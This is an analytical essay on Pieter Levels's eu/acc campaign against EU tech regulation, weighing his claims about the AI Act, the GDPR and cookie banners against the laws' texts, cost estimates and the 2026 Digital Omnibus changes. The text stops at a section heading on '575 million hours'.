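# Pieter Levels's opposition to the EU AI Act and European tech regulation

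## Who Pieter Levels is and what he argues

Pieter Levels is a Dutch software founder who has campaigned since April 2024 against European Union rules on artificial intelligence, personal data and online business. He posts on X as levelsio, and his campaign is called eu/acc, short for "European accelerationism". Its main targets are the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data. Levels argues that such laws burden small companies far more than large ones and are the reason Europe has fallen behind the United States and China in technology.

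Levels, who now lives in Portugal, says on his site that he runs his companies with no funding, employees or office. He left the Netherlands in 2013 and, while travelling, built Nomad List, a site for people who work on the move, and Remote OK, a job board. In 2022 and 2023 he added the AI image products Avatar AI, Interior AI and Photo AI. John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Levels on his podcast, Cheeky Pint, and said the companies made a total of $3.1 million a year. Levels's interest in company size goes back to at least 2010, when he wrote his bachelor's thesis on whether small firms innovate more than large ones.

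Working alone shapes his view of regulation fairly directly. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Pieter Levels*, he explained that he builds a product in about two weeks, puts it online and sees whether anyone pays, without having to "ask legal" first. He told Collison that he dislikes managing people, and that he uses a language model to moderate a chat group of 40,000 members because he would otherwise have had to hire someone. Filling in forms therefore takes time away from building, and a compliance officer would be his first employee.

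### The laws, and how the EU makes them

Levels usually names the same half-dozen laws:

- The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to how risky their use is.
- The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) governs what organisations may do with personal data. It has applied since May 2018.
- The ePrivacy rules cover cookies and other access to people's devices, including connected cars and televisions, as the law firm Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* explains.
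- The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the rules for online platforms.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) concerns fair competition online and restrains "gatekeepers", the very largest platforms. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*, a paper by a civil liberties group that supports the rules, describes both platform laws in these terms.
- VAT MOSS is the scheme for reporting VAT on digital sales to consumers in other EU countries.

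Two items on his list need correction. VAT MOSS simplified filing by letting a seller submit a single return in one country instead of registering in every country where he had customers. Levels objects to the underlying rule that the seller owes VAT at the customer's national rate. The "ePrivacy Regulation" was a 2017 proposal that never became law, and the cookie rule he dislikes is in the older ePrivacy Directive.

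He is also partly wrong about where the laws come from. In a public question session in February 2025, he wrote that the European Commission "is not democratically elected and creates the laws in the EU". Voters do not elect the commissioners, though the European Parliament votes on them before they take office. But the Commission only proposes laws. A proposal takes effect when the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, have both adopted it, usually after changing it substantially. The AI Act went through this process between 2021 and 2024, as did the later plan to loosen it, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) described the plan in March as broadly approved by EU countries but not yet final. The Parliament adopted it in June, according to Verfassungsblog's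 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

The Commission wrote the first draft of the AI Act, but elected politicians then passed it, which limits how much the Commission can be blamed for it.

### The campaign, 2024 to 2026

Levels launched eu/acc in a post on X on 29 April 2024, with the slogan "Innovate, don't regulate". He called it a counter to a "degrowth anti-tech anti-capitalist mind virus", a phrase that still appears in the *Manifesto* on the campaign's web page. He modelled it on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an American movement that Guillaume Verdon started under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Peadar Coyle, an audio-software founder and one of e/acc's European followers, described that movement to the start-up news site Sifted as a reaction to "doomerism" about AI taking over the world. When Levels launched eu/acc, the European Parliament had already held its main vote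 on the AI Act, in March.

Levels shared the name eu/acc with the investor Andreas Klinger and a group of other founders, who published their own eu/acc manifesto in May 2024. *Eu/acc wants to show European tech isn't just a meme* (Wanat, 2024) presented Klinger as the movement's leader. Klinger's emphasis differed from Levels's. He told Sifted that the most important problem was fragmentation, since company law and tax differ across 27 countries and a foreign investor therefore needs expensive lawyers to put money into a small European firm. He wanted a common European company form and was tired of people "just complaining" about the EU.

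Levels first claimed results in two posts in September 2024. On the 9th he published *My recommendations for mario draghi's EU competitiveness report*, seven proposals he said he had given to Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president, who was writing a report on Europe's economy for the Commission. A week later Thierry Breton, the French commissioner most associated with the AI Act and the DSA, resigned. In *Thierry Breton resigns after EU AI Act and DSA criticism*, Levels called him the "primary opponent of technological progress" in the EU and said that the AI Act "made it impossible to build an AI startup in Europe". He took the resignation as a sign that posting about Europe's problems was working. In his resignation letter, Breton instead cited a quarrel with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had asked France to nominate someone else.

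In December 2024, posting as levelsio on the campaign's Telegram channel, Levels still offered to advise any politician who asked, and said he preferred to stay out of politics directly. Days later he took a harsher tone, describing Europe as ruled by "rich nepotist families" who own its big companies, and the Commission as an "unelected clique of corporatist cronies" that opposes start-ups because they threaten those companies.

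In February 2025 Levels, posting as levelsio, took questions on Product Hunt, a site where founders present new products. The session, *eu/acc AMA*, is the fullest statement of his views so far, and much of what follows draws on it. On 10 April 2025, in *Europe wants to reduce its anti-AI act and GDPR*, he responded to reports that the Commission would cut the paperwork required by what he called the "Anti-AI Act". He wrote that the law made it "nearly impossible" for AI companies to operate legally in Europe; the previous September he had said it was impossible. He also wrote that the Commission wanted to "scrap" the GDPR, although three days earlier his campaign had shared news of a proposal to cut it back.

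After that, less of his long-form writing is on record. The headlines of the longer posts that Levels lists on his site include "The European Commission is the cancer rotting the EU from within" and several complaints about the EU's publicly funded "AI factories", which in his view offer too little computing power and require too many ethical questionnaires. Since mid-August 2026 he has added one on how strongly wealth "inverse correlates with regulatory burden". None of the headlines mentions the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package that would change the AI Act, the GDPR and the cookie rule, although it is the closest the EU has come to doing what he wants. A directory entry for the *eu/acc* campaign lists plans to scale down the GDPR, water down the AI Act and repeal the cookie laws among the campaign's achievements.

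### The argument

Levels makes his case in scattered posts and answers, but the steps connect.

Levels's argument begins with the cost of compliance, which he treats as roughly fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that obeying a law takes €50,000 of legal and engineering time whatever the size of the company. That is a tenth of revenue for a firm that takes in €500,000, but a millionth for one that takes in €50 billion, so the same rule makes the smaller firm less competitive. Levels's own examples are charging the right VAT rate in 27 countries, following "every little GDPR rule", and having to register "for every single thing you do related to AI". The last is an exaggeration, since the AI Act's registration duty mainly concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The general argument is sound wherever a law imposes the same work on every company, but Levels doesn't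 examine the text of the AI Act or the GDPR to establish how far they do that.

He also argues that legal risk, apart from paperwork, is harder on start-ups than on large companies. He says Meta can risk breaking the law when it trains its Llama models because a fine won't bankrupt it, while a start-up "would get crushed". Ben Griese, an American taking part in the session, asked why breaking the law was a good example and said deregulation would just make it easier for giant companies to get away with things. Griese seems right on this limited point, since removing penalties would do nothing to restrain Meta if the problem is that it can absorb them.

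By December 2024 Levels had moved from saying that rules help incumbents to saying that incumbents are behind them. His evidence is weak, little more than Breton's career in large French companies. Meanwhile, large companies have been lobbying against regulation. *Between the lines* (2024), from the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 157 corporate contributions among the 236 that Draghi received, including some from Amazon and the employers' federation BusinessEurope, against 12 from NGOs, unions, and consumer and patient groups. It blamed the corporate contributions for the "aggressive deregulation agenda" of Draghi's report. Bruegel notes that Big Tech also supports the plan to loosen the AI Act. A company can gain an edge over smaller rivals from a rule and still prefer to be rid of it, so this lobbying doesn't refute the fixed-cost point, but it does make it hard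 to believe that incumbents ordered the rules for their own protection.

Levels told Draghi that Europe regulated AI before it had contributed much to the field, and so "stifled any potential innovation in AI from the start". He also thinks founders have little reason to move to a place that advertises itself as anti-AI. This could well be true of founders deciding where to go after 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. But the timing also weakens his case, because if Europe had almost no leading AI companies when the Act arrived, something else explains why it had so few.

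Levels also says that regulation and taxes take away the reward for starting a company, so ambitious founders leave and those who stay learn to be timid. Several people in the session thought instead that Europeans vote for cautious laws because they are already cautious. One called the core problem "social and spiritual". Levels agreed that the culture was "anti-entrepreneurial" but said the lack of financial reward had made it so. His own story doesn't fit that explanation well. When he said after university that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, his classmates, who were studying business, laughed at him, and people in Amsterdam asked when he would get a real job. He left in 2013, before VAT MOSS (2015) and the GDPR (2018).

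Levels concludes that the laws "directly caused" Europe's loss of whatever technological lead it had over the past decade. This can't be true of the whole list, again because of the dates. The Parliament and Council adopted the DSA and the DMA in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, so only the GDPR, VAT and the cookie rule could account for most of the decade. At least one person he cites in support also blames underinvestment. In October 2024 he praised Emmanuel Macron as the only European leader who understood the situation, and quoted his warning: "We are overregulating and underinvesting."

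Levels says very little about what the laws are for. He grants that they "all had good intentions". His recommendations to Draghi contain one sentence on the dangers of AI, "Any technology can be used for good or bad", followed by examples of good uses in medical diagnosis and programming. He doesn't discuss the kinds of harm the AI Act addresses, such as a faulty system that rejects job applicants or marks students down. This is a little odd, because he deals with AI risk in his own work. He told Fridman that the image models behind products like his tend to produce nudity, that he writes instructions to prevent it, and that a Google system checks every photo before the user sees it. His stated reason was that journalists get very angry. More recently he has worried in public about AI replacing all human writing on the internet, and about AI companies taking over the businesses of people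 like himself, but he has not connected either worry to regulation like the EU's.

### What he would change

The campaign's central proposal is to exempt businesses with annual revenue below €10 million from "complex regulations" such as VAT MOSS, the GDPR and the AI Act. The version for Draghi also included "certain labor laws", which later versions drop. Levels argues that companies above the threshold can afford to comply. His own business would be well below it, by the figure Collison gave.

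The other recommendations to Draghi were a single European company form (now usually called EU Inc), fully online company registration, no corporate tax for a new firm's first three years, taxing stock options when employees sell the shares rather than when they exercise the options, a friendlier attitude to AI, and more teaching about AI in schools. The manifesto grew to twelve points, including nuclear power, bankruptcy law, free speech, skilled immigration, repeal of the cookie law and English as the EU's primary language. Several of these are unrelated to the AI Act or the GDPR, and the tax proposals are largely a matter for national governments. In a later headline, he reports that the Netherlands has changed its stock option tax in the way he wanted.

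Levels went further in the Product Hunt session. When asked which changes would do the most for the least effort, he called for the immediate repeal of the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA, the ePrivacy Regulation and the AI Act. He also asked to exempt small businesses from "complex regulations like these". The two requests are hard to reconcile, because repealing the laws would make an exemption from them unnecessary. Griese then suggested regulating large corporations more as they grow and loosening the rules for small ones, and Levels replied, "Yep I agree with this." Within one conversation, he had therefore backed both abolishing the rules for large companies such as Meta and keeping them.

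Repeal and the exemption rest on different arguments, though the exemption could be read as a fallback in case repeal fails. If the problem is that a fixed cost crushes small firms, the exemption addresses it. Repeal makes sense only if the rules are bad for everyone. Levels would then have to show that they achieve little, which he attempts only for cookie banners. The DMA shows the difference most clearly. It binds a handful of giant platforms, so a one-person company would save nothing in compliance costs from its repeal and might lose some protection. Levels's complaint about it, in September 2024, was that he could no longer find Google Maps from Google's search page. That is a reasonable complaint from a user, but it has no bearing on start-up costs.

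One problem with the exemption is that revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a product can do. Levels's first start-up, Play My Inbox, logged into people's Gmail accounts and searched their messages for YouTube links. It had tens of thousands of users and no revenue. He told Fridman that it raised "privacy concerns", though he didn't save anything. Under his proposal, the GDPR wouldn't apply to a product like that, even if its maker were less scrupulous. Another participant in the session defended the GDPR, arguing that most Europeans want it to exist and want control over their data, so if the paperwork is excessive, Levels should target the paperwork.

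Levels is hostile to Brussels but not to the EU itself. He told the session that he was "very in favor of a federal union of Europe" and complained that the European left is pro-EU and anti-business while the right is pro-business and anti-EU. Someone pointed out that ALDE, the European liberal party, is both pro-EU and pro-business. He would replace the Commission with a "fully democratically elected government body". He also wants EU Inc to have its own tax system and courts, as a "28th regime" alongside the 27 national ones. Under the current treaties, the Commission would have to propose most of that.

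### His claim of influence

Levels says that Draghi asked for his recommendations, that they had a call, and that the text he wrote "is included in the report". The campaign's manifesto says that the Commission turned the report into its Competitiveness Compass, a policy plan of January 2025, and then began work on the GDPR and the AI Act "based on eu/acc's recommendations".

It is quite believable that Draghi consulted Levels. Soler (2024), in *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, writes that Draghi's team took its 236 contributions in writing or in meetings, and a call with a well-known founder would fit. Neither Soler nor Corporate Europe Observatory mentions Levels when describing the published list of contributors, but both give only a few examples, so this doesn't show whether he was consulted.

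Inclusion in the report is a stronger claim, and Levels cites no page or passage for it. In the trade press article *Pieter Levels influences report on European competitiveness*, Flanders reported that six of his suggestions "made the final report", but the six are headings from Levels's own post, and Flanders admits being unsure what Levels said to Draghi. Where the report and Levels's recommendations overlap, other people had been asking for the same things. Draghi recommended an EU-wide legal form for innovative start-ups. Klinger's group had written to Draghi with that idea by June 2024, and Klinger says he gave a talk about European standardisation about 15 years before that, when he was starting his first company. On small firms, the EPP Group, the centre-right bloc in the Parliament, welcomed Draghi's call for a significant cut in reporting obligations, which is much less than an exemption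 from whole laws.

Some later links in the chain are better supported than others. The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* confirms that the Compass builds on Draghi's analysis. It also dates von der Leyen's request for the report to September 2023, seven months before eu/acc existed, so the Commission was already worried about competitiveness when Levels began to post about it. Inayatullah (2025), in *EU proposes softening AI and data privacy regulations*, described the November 2025 proposals as a response to calls from businesses and member states. Levels was a vocal member of the business group. But the governments had votes in the Council and the companies had lobbyists in Brussels, and the only evidence that his recommendations influenced the Commission is that the proposals came after them.

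## What the AI Act requires of a small company

Levels claimed that the AI Act "made it impossible to build an AI startup in Europe" and that founders must register "every single thing you do related to AI". Under the Act's text, both claims are false for most small AI companies. They are much closer to the truth for the minority whose products grade students, screen job applicants or help make similar decisions about people.

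### Tiers, roles and registration

The Act has four tiers:

- Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and inferring the emotions of employees or students.
- High-risk systems carry the heavy duties. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). The others serve uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and courts and elections.
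- Article 50 sets transparency duties. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and synthetic images, sound, video and text must carry a marking.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, is free of specific duties. A company only has to support its staff in learning about the AI they use.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate duties. They must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Very few small companies train general-purpose models.

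The Act also separates the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The provider has most of the obligations. A founder who builds a CV filter on someone else's language model is the provider of that filter, and the employer who buys it is the deployer.

Providers must also register Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*. A provider who concludes that a product in an Annex III area is not high-risk must still register it, and this requirement is the best evidence for Levels's complaint. A founder whose product falls outside Annex III does not have to register it.

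The duties take effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's timetable and the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which changed several of them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties for companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
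| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and marking by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

No company had any obligations under the Act in September 2024, when Levels wrote on the eu/acc channel that it had made AI start-ups impossible. Only the bans and the literacy duty applied in February 2025, when he complained about registration. In practice nobody has to register even now, because registration depends on the high-risk classification, and those rules start in December 2027. Founders plan ahead, so a law can deter them before it applies, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Levels made.

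The fines are also milder for small firms than critics often suggest. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists ceilings of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. For a small or medium-sized company, the ceiling is the lower figure in each pair. Silicon Continent's *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, a critical essay, warns of a fine up to the higher of €15 million or 3%, but that rule applies to large companies. With Levels's reported revenue of $3.1 million, the maximum would be about $217,000 for a banned practice and $93,000 for most other breaches. Fines of that size would hurt the business but not "crush" it, though an order to take its only product off the market might.

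### Example one: a portrait service

Suppose a founder working alone runs a website like Levels's Photo AI, where customers upload photos of themselves and receive studio-style portraits. The founder adapts an image model that another company trained. Because the service carries the founder's name, the founder is the provider of an AI system.

The Act doesn't ban making portraits, but since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps built for the purpose, as well as any system where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A portrait service risks falling under the ban because a customer can upload photos of someone else. The models increase that risk. Levels told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people had trained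 the photorealistic ones on pornography, and that pornography is still at the core of the models in use. The instructions and image filter he described are the kinds of safeguard that the new law's recitals list, but the founder must also correct misuse that people report.

The service isn't high-risk either, so the company doesn't have to register it. The biometrics entry in Annex III covers identifying people, sorting them by sensitive traits and reading their emotions, and the service does none of these.

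The founder has to mark the portraits as AI-generated in a form that software can read, for example with an invisible watermark. If the model's developer has already built one in, most of that work is done. The founder doesn't have to put a visible label on the portraits, but a customer who uses one professionally may have to disclose that AI made it if it could pass for a real photograph.

Fine-tuning the model almost certainly doesn't make the founder a model provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting an image model to one face takes minutes on a single graphics processor, while training the original takes weeks on a large cluster.

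The founder needs a filter, a way for people to report misuse, and a watermark, and has no staff whose AI literacy needs support. The GDPR requires more of a business that stores people's faces, but Levels's claims about the AI Act are wrong for a company like his own. The most serious of these duties, preventing intimate images, was added after he made those claims, by the 2026 package that was meant to loosen the Act.

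### Example two: a homework tool

In *Let Europeans use AI*, Simon Grimm imagines a maths teacher in spring 2028 who spends a weekend building a tool for his class. Students take a weekly quiz and then receive homework suited to their level. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes, and argues that the Act would treat the tool as high-risk.

The Act applies only if the tool is an AI system. Software written with the help of AI may not use any AI when it runs, as a reader pointed out under Grimm's post. A fixed rule that sends easier exercises to everyone who scores below 60% probably falls outside the Act, but a language model that marks answers and writes new exercises falls inside it. The teacher isn't selling anything, but Grimm thinks the teacher is still "putting into service" a system at work, which is enough for the Act to apply.

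Annex III covers systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning, which describes the tool almost exactly. An exception exists for narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, and assessing each student's ability over time is probably profiling. A founder can't avoid the rules with a disclaimer, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing promotes them.

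Grimm therefore seems right about the classification. The provider would have to:

- identify the risks to students and keep reducing them for as long as the tool is in use;
- check the quality of the data used to train or test it;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and have the system keep logs;
- make sure a teacher can oversee and overrule it, and that it is accurate and secure enough;
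- run a quality management system, monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents;
- declare that it complies, and register it.

A public school would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. The Silicon Continent essay also lists a certificate from a designated authority and a representative in the EU, but neither requirement applies to a European founder of an education company. Such a company assesses its own system, because within Annex III only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, and only providers outside the EU need a representative.

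For this product, Levels's complaint about registration is accurate, although registration means one database entry per system. "Impossible" is too strong for a company with funding and staff, but it is close to accurate for a teacher's weekend project or for a founder who, like Levels, launches products in two weeks. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur with a similar tutoring product who said he would stay out of Europe because his model would soon be illegal there. Only the feature that inferred students' emotions to adapt to their frustration was illegal, and the rest was legal but expensive.

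A high-risk tool on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. This exemption helps makers of stable products more than it helps a founder who rewrites the software every week.

### Why small firms aren't exempt, and what it costs them

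The heavy duties concern decisions about schooling, jobs and liberty that people can't easily escape. Someone who dislikes an AI portrait can ask for a refund, but if a faulty filter discards a job applicant's CV, the applicant usually never finds out, and was never the filter's customer. The size of the company that made the filter makes no difference to the applicant. If a two-person firm's filter has a 2% error rate and the firm sells it to 300 employers who each receive 1,000 applications a year, it wrongly rejects 6,000 applications a year.

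Some people who work with start-ups accept this. One contributor to TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* noted that a solo founder with a hiring tool has the same obligations as a global enterprise, but called the framework "broadly the right one". Estonian commentators in Fortune (2025) argued that strong rules would increase trust in AI in an already risk-averse culture, and that Europe should cut ordinary business bureaucracy instead.

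The reply is that the Act also burdens firms that turn out to have few obligations. They first have to find out which tier they are in, and that can be hard. Grimm's example of a high-risk system is an electrician's software that assigns employees to jobs by availability and skills. But Annex III covers assigning work by individual behaviour or personal traits. Skills might count as traits, but availability surely doesn't. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on such questions by February 2026. The law firm Paul Weiss described them as still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, and the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to draft guidelines in September.

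Technical standards are late as well. A provider who follows an official standard can presume that the product complies. Without one, a founder has to guess what level of accuracy or oversight is "appropriate", or pay a lawyer for an opinion. The European Union agreed with critics on this point, conceding in the recitals to the Omnibus that the delays had produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

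It is difficult to say how heavy the burden will be, because the high-risk duties haven't started and every estimate is a forecast. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The consultants who produced those figures, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated the working time each duty would take and priced it at a standard wage. They estimated that a quality management system built from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included that full amount in his estimate of up to €400,000 for a small firm with a high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies objected that many firms already have a quality management system.

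The low figure is probably too low for a one-person company, which doesn't have a quality system. The high figure is probably too high, since the Act lets a firm scale its quality system to its size. Even €50,000 would be a lot for a founder with no revenue yet, so Levels's argument about fixed costs holds in that case.

Other cost estimates are weaker. Mieczkowski of Digital Poland told Sifted that a start-up would have to ask investors for $1 million just "to understand what's going on", but gave no method for the figure. Grimm cites GDPR compliance costs of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and up to $70 million for large ones, and finds similar costs plausible for the AI Act. But the GDPR applies to almost every company that holds personal data, while the Act's high-risk rules cover a list of uses. The European founder who blogs as Mean CEO writes that, for most self-funded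 founders, the Act is "largely not the emergency the consultants want you to believe". She says the mistake is to assume that it applies in full before checking.

### The June 2025 letter

Founders with far more staff than Levels were worried too. On 30 June 2025, Sifted published a letter from nearly 30 founders and investors in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze. The signatories included Anton Osika of the AI coding company Lovable, Max Junestrand of the legal AI company Legora and Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia. They wanted "a workable implementation plan" in place of a "rushed ticking time bomb".

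Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, shared Levels's view that bigger players can absorb the cost, and expected less innovation and more concentration as a result. Synthesia's Alexandru Voica worried that each country would interpret the rules differently, which is an argument for better common rules rather than no rules. The signatories asked for a pause, not repeal. Some of them also weaken the claim of impossibility, since Lovable and Legora both grew up in Stockholm while the Act was becoming law.

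The Commission at first refused to pause anything, and the duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules.

### Testing the €10 million exemption

Levels's €10 million exemption would free the portrait service from only two duties: adding a watermark and running a filter that Levels had installed before any law required it. It would free the homework company from nearly all of its duties. The exemption would therefore mostly benefit small companies with high-risk products, the ones whose mistakes hurt people other than their customers.

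Students and job applicants would lose the most. They would have no assurance that anyone had tested the system, kept logs or made it possible for a human to overrule it. A large employer could also buy its hiring filter from a tiny supplier and receive no documentation, so big companies would benefit from the exemption too. Levels's version has no exception for banned practices, so a nudification app with €2 million in revenue would escape the ban.

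Revenue doesn't track these risks, as Levels's own Play My Inbox showed, and a start-up earns the least when its product is newest and least tested. The number of people a system affects and what it decides about them would be much better measures. The Act's tiers already take into account what a system decides.

EU law does sometimes exempt firms by size, though. Orrick's *How Startups Can Navigate Through the Digital and AI Law Maze* (2025) notes that the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices, partially exempts small and medium-sized companies. An exemption from some of the AI Act's paperwork that kept the bans and basic safety duties would be easier to defend than the one Levels proposes.

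The Act's relief for smaller companies goes some way towards that. It extends beyond €10 million in turnover, to companies with up to €50 million and fewer than 250 staff. It lightens their duties without removing any, so a founder with a grading tool would still have to do every item on the list. These companies can use a short form for their technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept. They can also set up a simpler quality management system, an option that only the very smallest firms had before 2026. They get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, but countries now have until August 2027 to open them.

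### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

Its largest concession is the delay of 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for regulated products. The European Union also extended much of the small-company relief to somewhat larger firms, so that a growing company doesn't lose all of it at once. Companies no longer have to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures that support it. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. Small firms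 also get help against large ones, because a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system can now be fined for breaking the existing requirement to agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide.

Levels got very little on registration. The Commission had proposed that providers should no longer have to register an Annex III product if they conclude it isn't high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but deleted two items from the form. They also added the ban on non-consensual intimate images and another on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

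Levels got neither repeal nor an exemption based on revenue. Grimm had complained that the Commission's draft didn't change the list of high-risk uses or the core obligations. The final law leaves both mostly unchanged, so the maths teacher in Grimm's example would still face those obligations in spring 2028. The Commission had also wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the missing standards, with a final deadline. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, so a small company with an Annex III product must meet all of those duties from 2 December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

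## Cookie banners and the GDPR

The eu/acc manifesto calls for repealing the cookie rule because it costs businesses money, annoys users and fails to protect their privacy. Levels has more support on this than on any of his other complaints, including from digital-rights groups that defend the GDPR. They disagree with him about who is to blame for the banners and what should replace them.

### Where the banners come from

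The cookie rule is in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive. The 2002 version let a website store data on a visitor's device unless the visitor objected. In 2009 the EU changed this to require consent in advance, mainly because Sony BMG had sold music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on customers' computers, as Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*. The same wording covers cookies because they are also stored on a person's device by an outsider. A site doesn't need consent for data that is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

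After getting consent to use the device, a site also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for any personal data it collects, as it already did under the 1995 data protection law that the GDPR replaced in 2018. The cookie rule uses the GDPR's definition of consent, which rules out pre-ticked boxes and notices that treat further browsing as agreement. Nouwens and colleagues argue that this definition changed little in law, because the EU's Court of Justice later read the older one just as strictly. In their view, firms rushed to install banners because they feared the GDPR's much larger fines. This fear is probably why so many people blame the GDPR for the banners.

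Repealing the GDPR alone wouldn't end cookie banners, because the duty to ask for consent is in the ePrivacy Directive. Repealing the cookie rule alone would remove many banners, but a site that builds advertising profiles would still need a legal basis under the GDPR, which is often consent. ICLE, a law and economics think tank critical of the GDPR, wants to repeal the cookie rule and rely on the GDPR's more flexible rules. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes in *Kill the Cookie Consents* that banners are still "alive and well" in the UK, even though it has left the EU.

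The "ePrivacy Regulation" on Levels's repeal list was meant to replace the Directive, but Parliament and the Council couldn't agree on a text. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to the web agency Matrix Internet, and the Directive stayed in force. Levels called for the Regulation's repeal that same month.

### Who is to blame

Supporters of the rule blame websites for the banners. A site that stores only what it needs in order to work doesn't have to show one, so most banners appear because the site has chosen to do more than that. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, says companies must ask people for consent "or simply leave them in peace". *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (Bruegel, 2025) gives the example of Zalando, an online clothes shop that shares visitors' data with companies including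 Facebook, Google, Pinterest, Snapchat and TikTok.

Companies also make banners worse than the law requires. Nouwens and colleagues scanned 254,148 popular websites in 31 countries. They found banners on 67% of the sites, but only 15% were minimally compliant, mostly because the others had no button for refusing. Specialist suppliers provide two-thirds of the banners, and three of them hold 37% of the market. The choice of supplier explained 18% of the variation in compliance, while regulators' guidance and fines had little visible effect. Regulators might therefore achieve more by pressing a few suppliers than by pursuing thousands of websites.

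The missing button matters because most people take the quickest way past a banner. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points (*Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, 2020). Even lawful banners can lead people to share more or less than they want. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found in 2025 that all-or-nothing buttons have this effect on many people, according to Bruegel, and that people would be better off setting their preferences once for all sites. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, concedes in its defence of the ePrivacy rules, *Cookies and consent* (2026), that most people don't consider these choices carefully.

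Critics reply that the rule covers far more than advertising. A founder who installs analytics to see how many people read the pricing page usually needs consent, even if the data never leaves the company. Some national regulators exempt simple audience measurement, but Legiscope's *Cookie Banner Fatigue* describes the conditions as narrow. Regulators also disagree about details. The French authority counts closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one doesn't, and the Danish one objects to green "accept" buttons. The law professor Kate Klonick argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025) that banners "do not prevent surveillance; they normalize it".

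Each side is right about a different kind of banner. Companies are at fault for banners that ask to share data with advertisers, because they chose to share it and often hide the option to refuse. The law is at fault when a small firm only wants to count its visitors, because the rule depends on whether a site stores or reads data on a device, regardless of how intrusive that is. Lawmakers also relied on websites to ask fairly, although many earn more when visitors agree.

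Levels is therefore mostly right that banners protect privacy badly. But repealing the cookie consent rule would let sites place trackers without asking. He wants to repeal the GDPR too, so nothing in his plan would replace the protection.

### The 575 million hours

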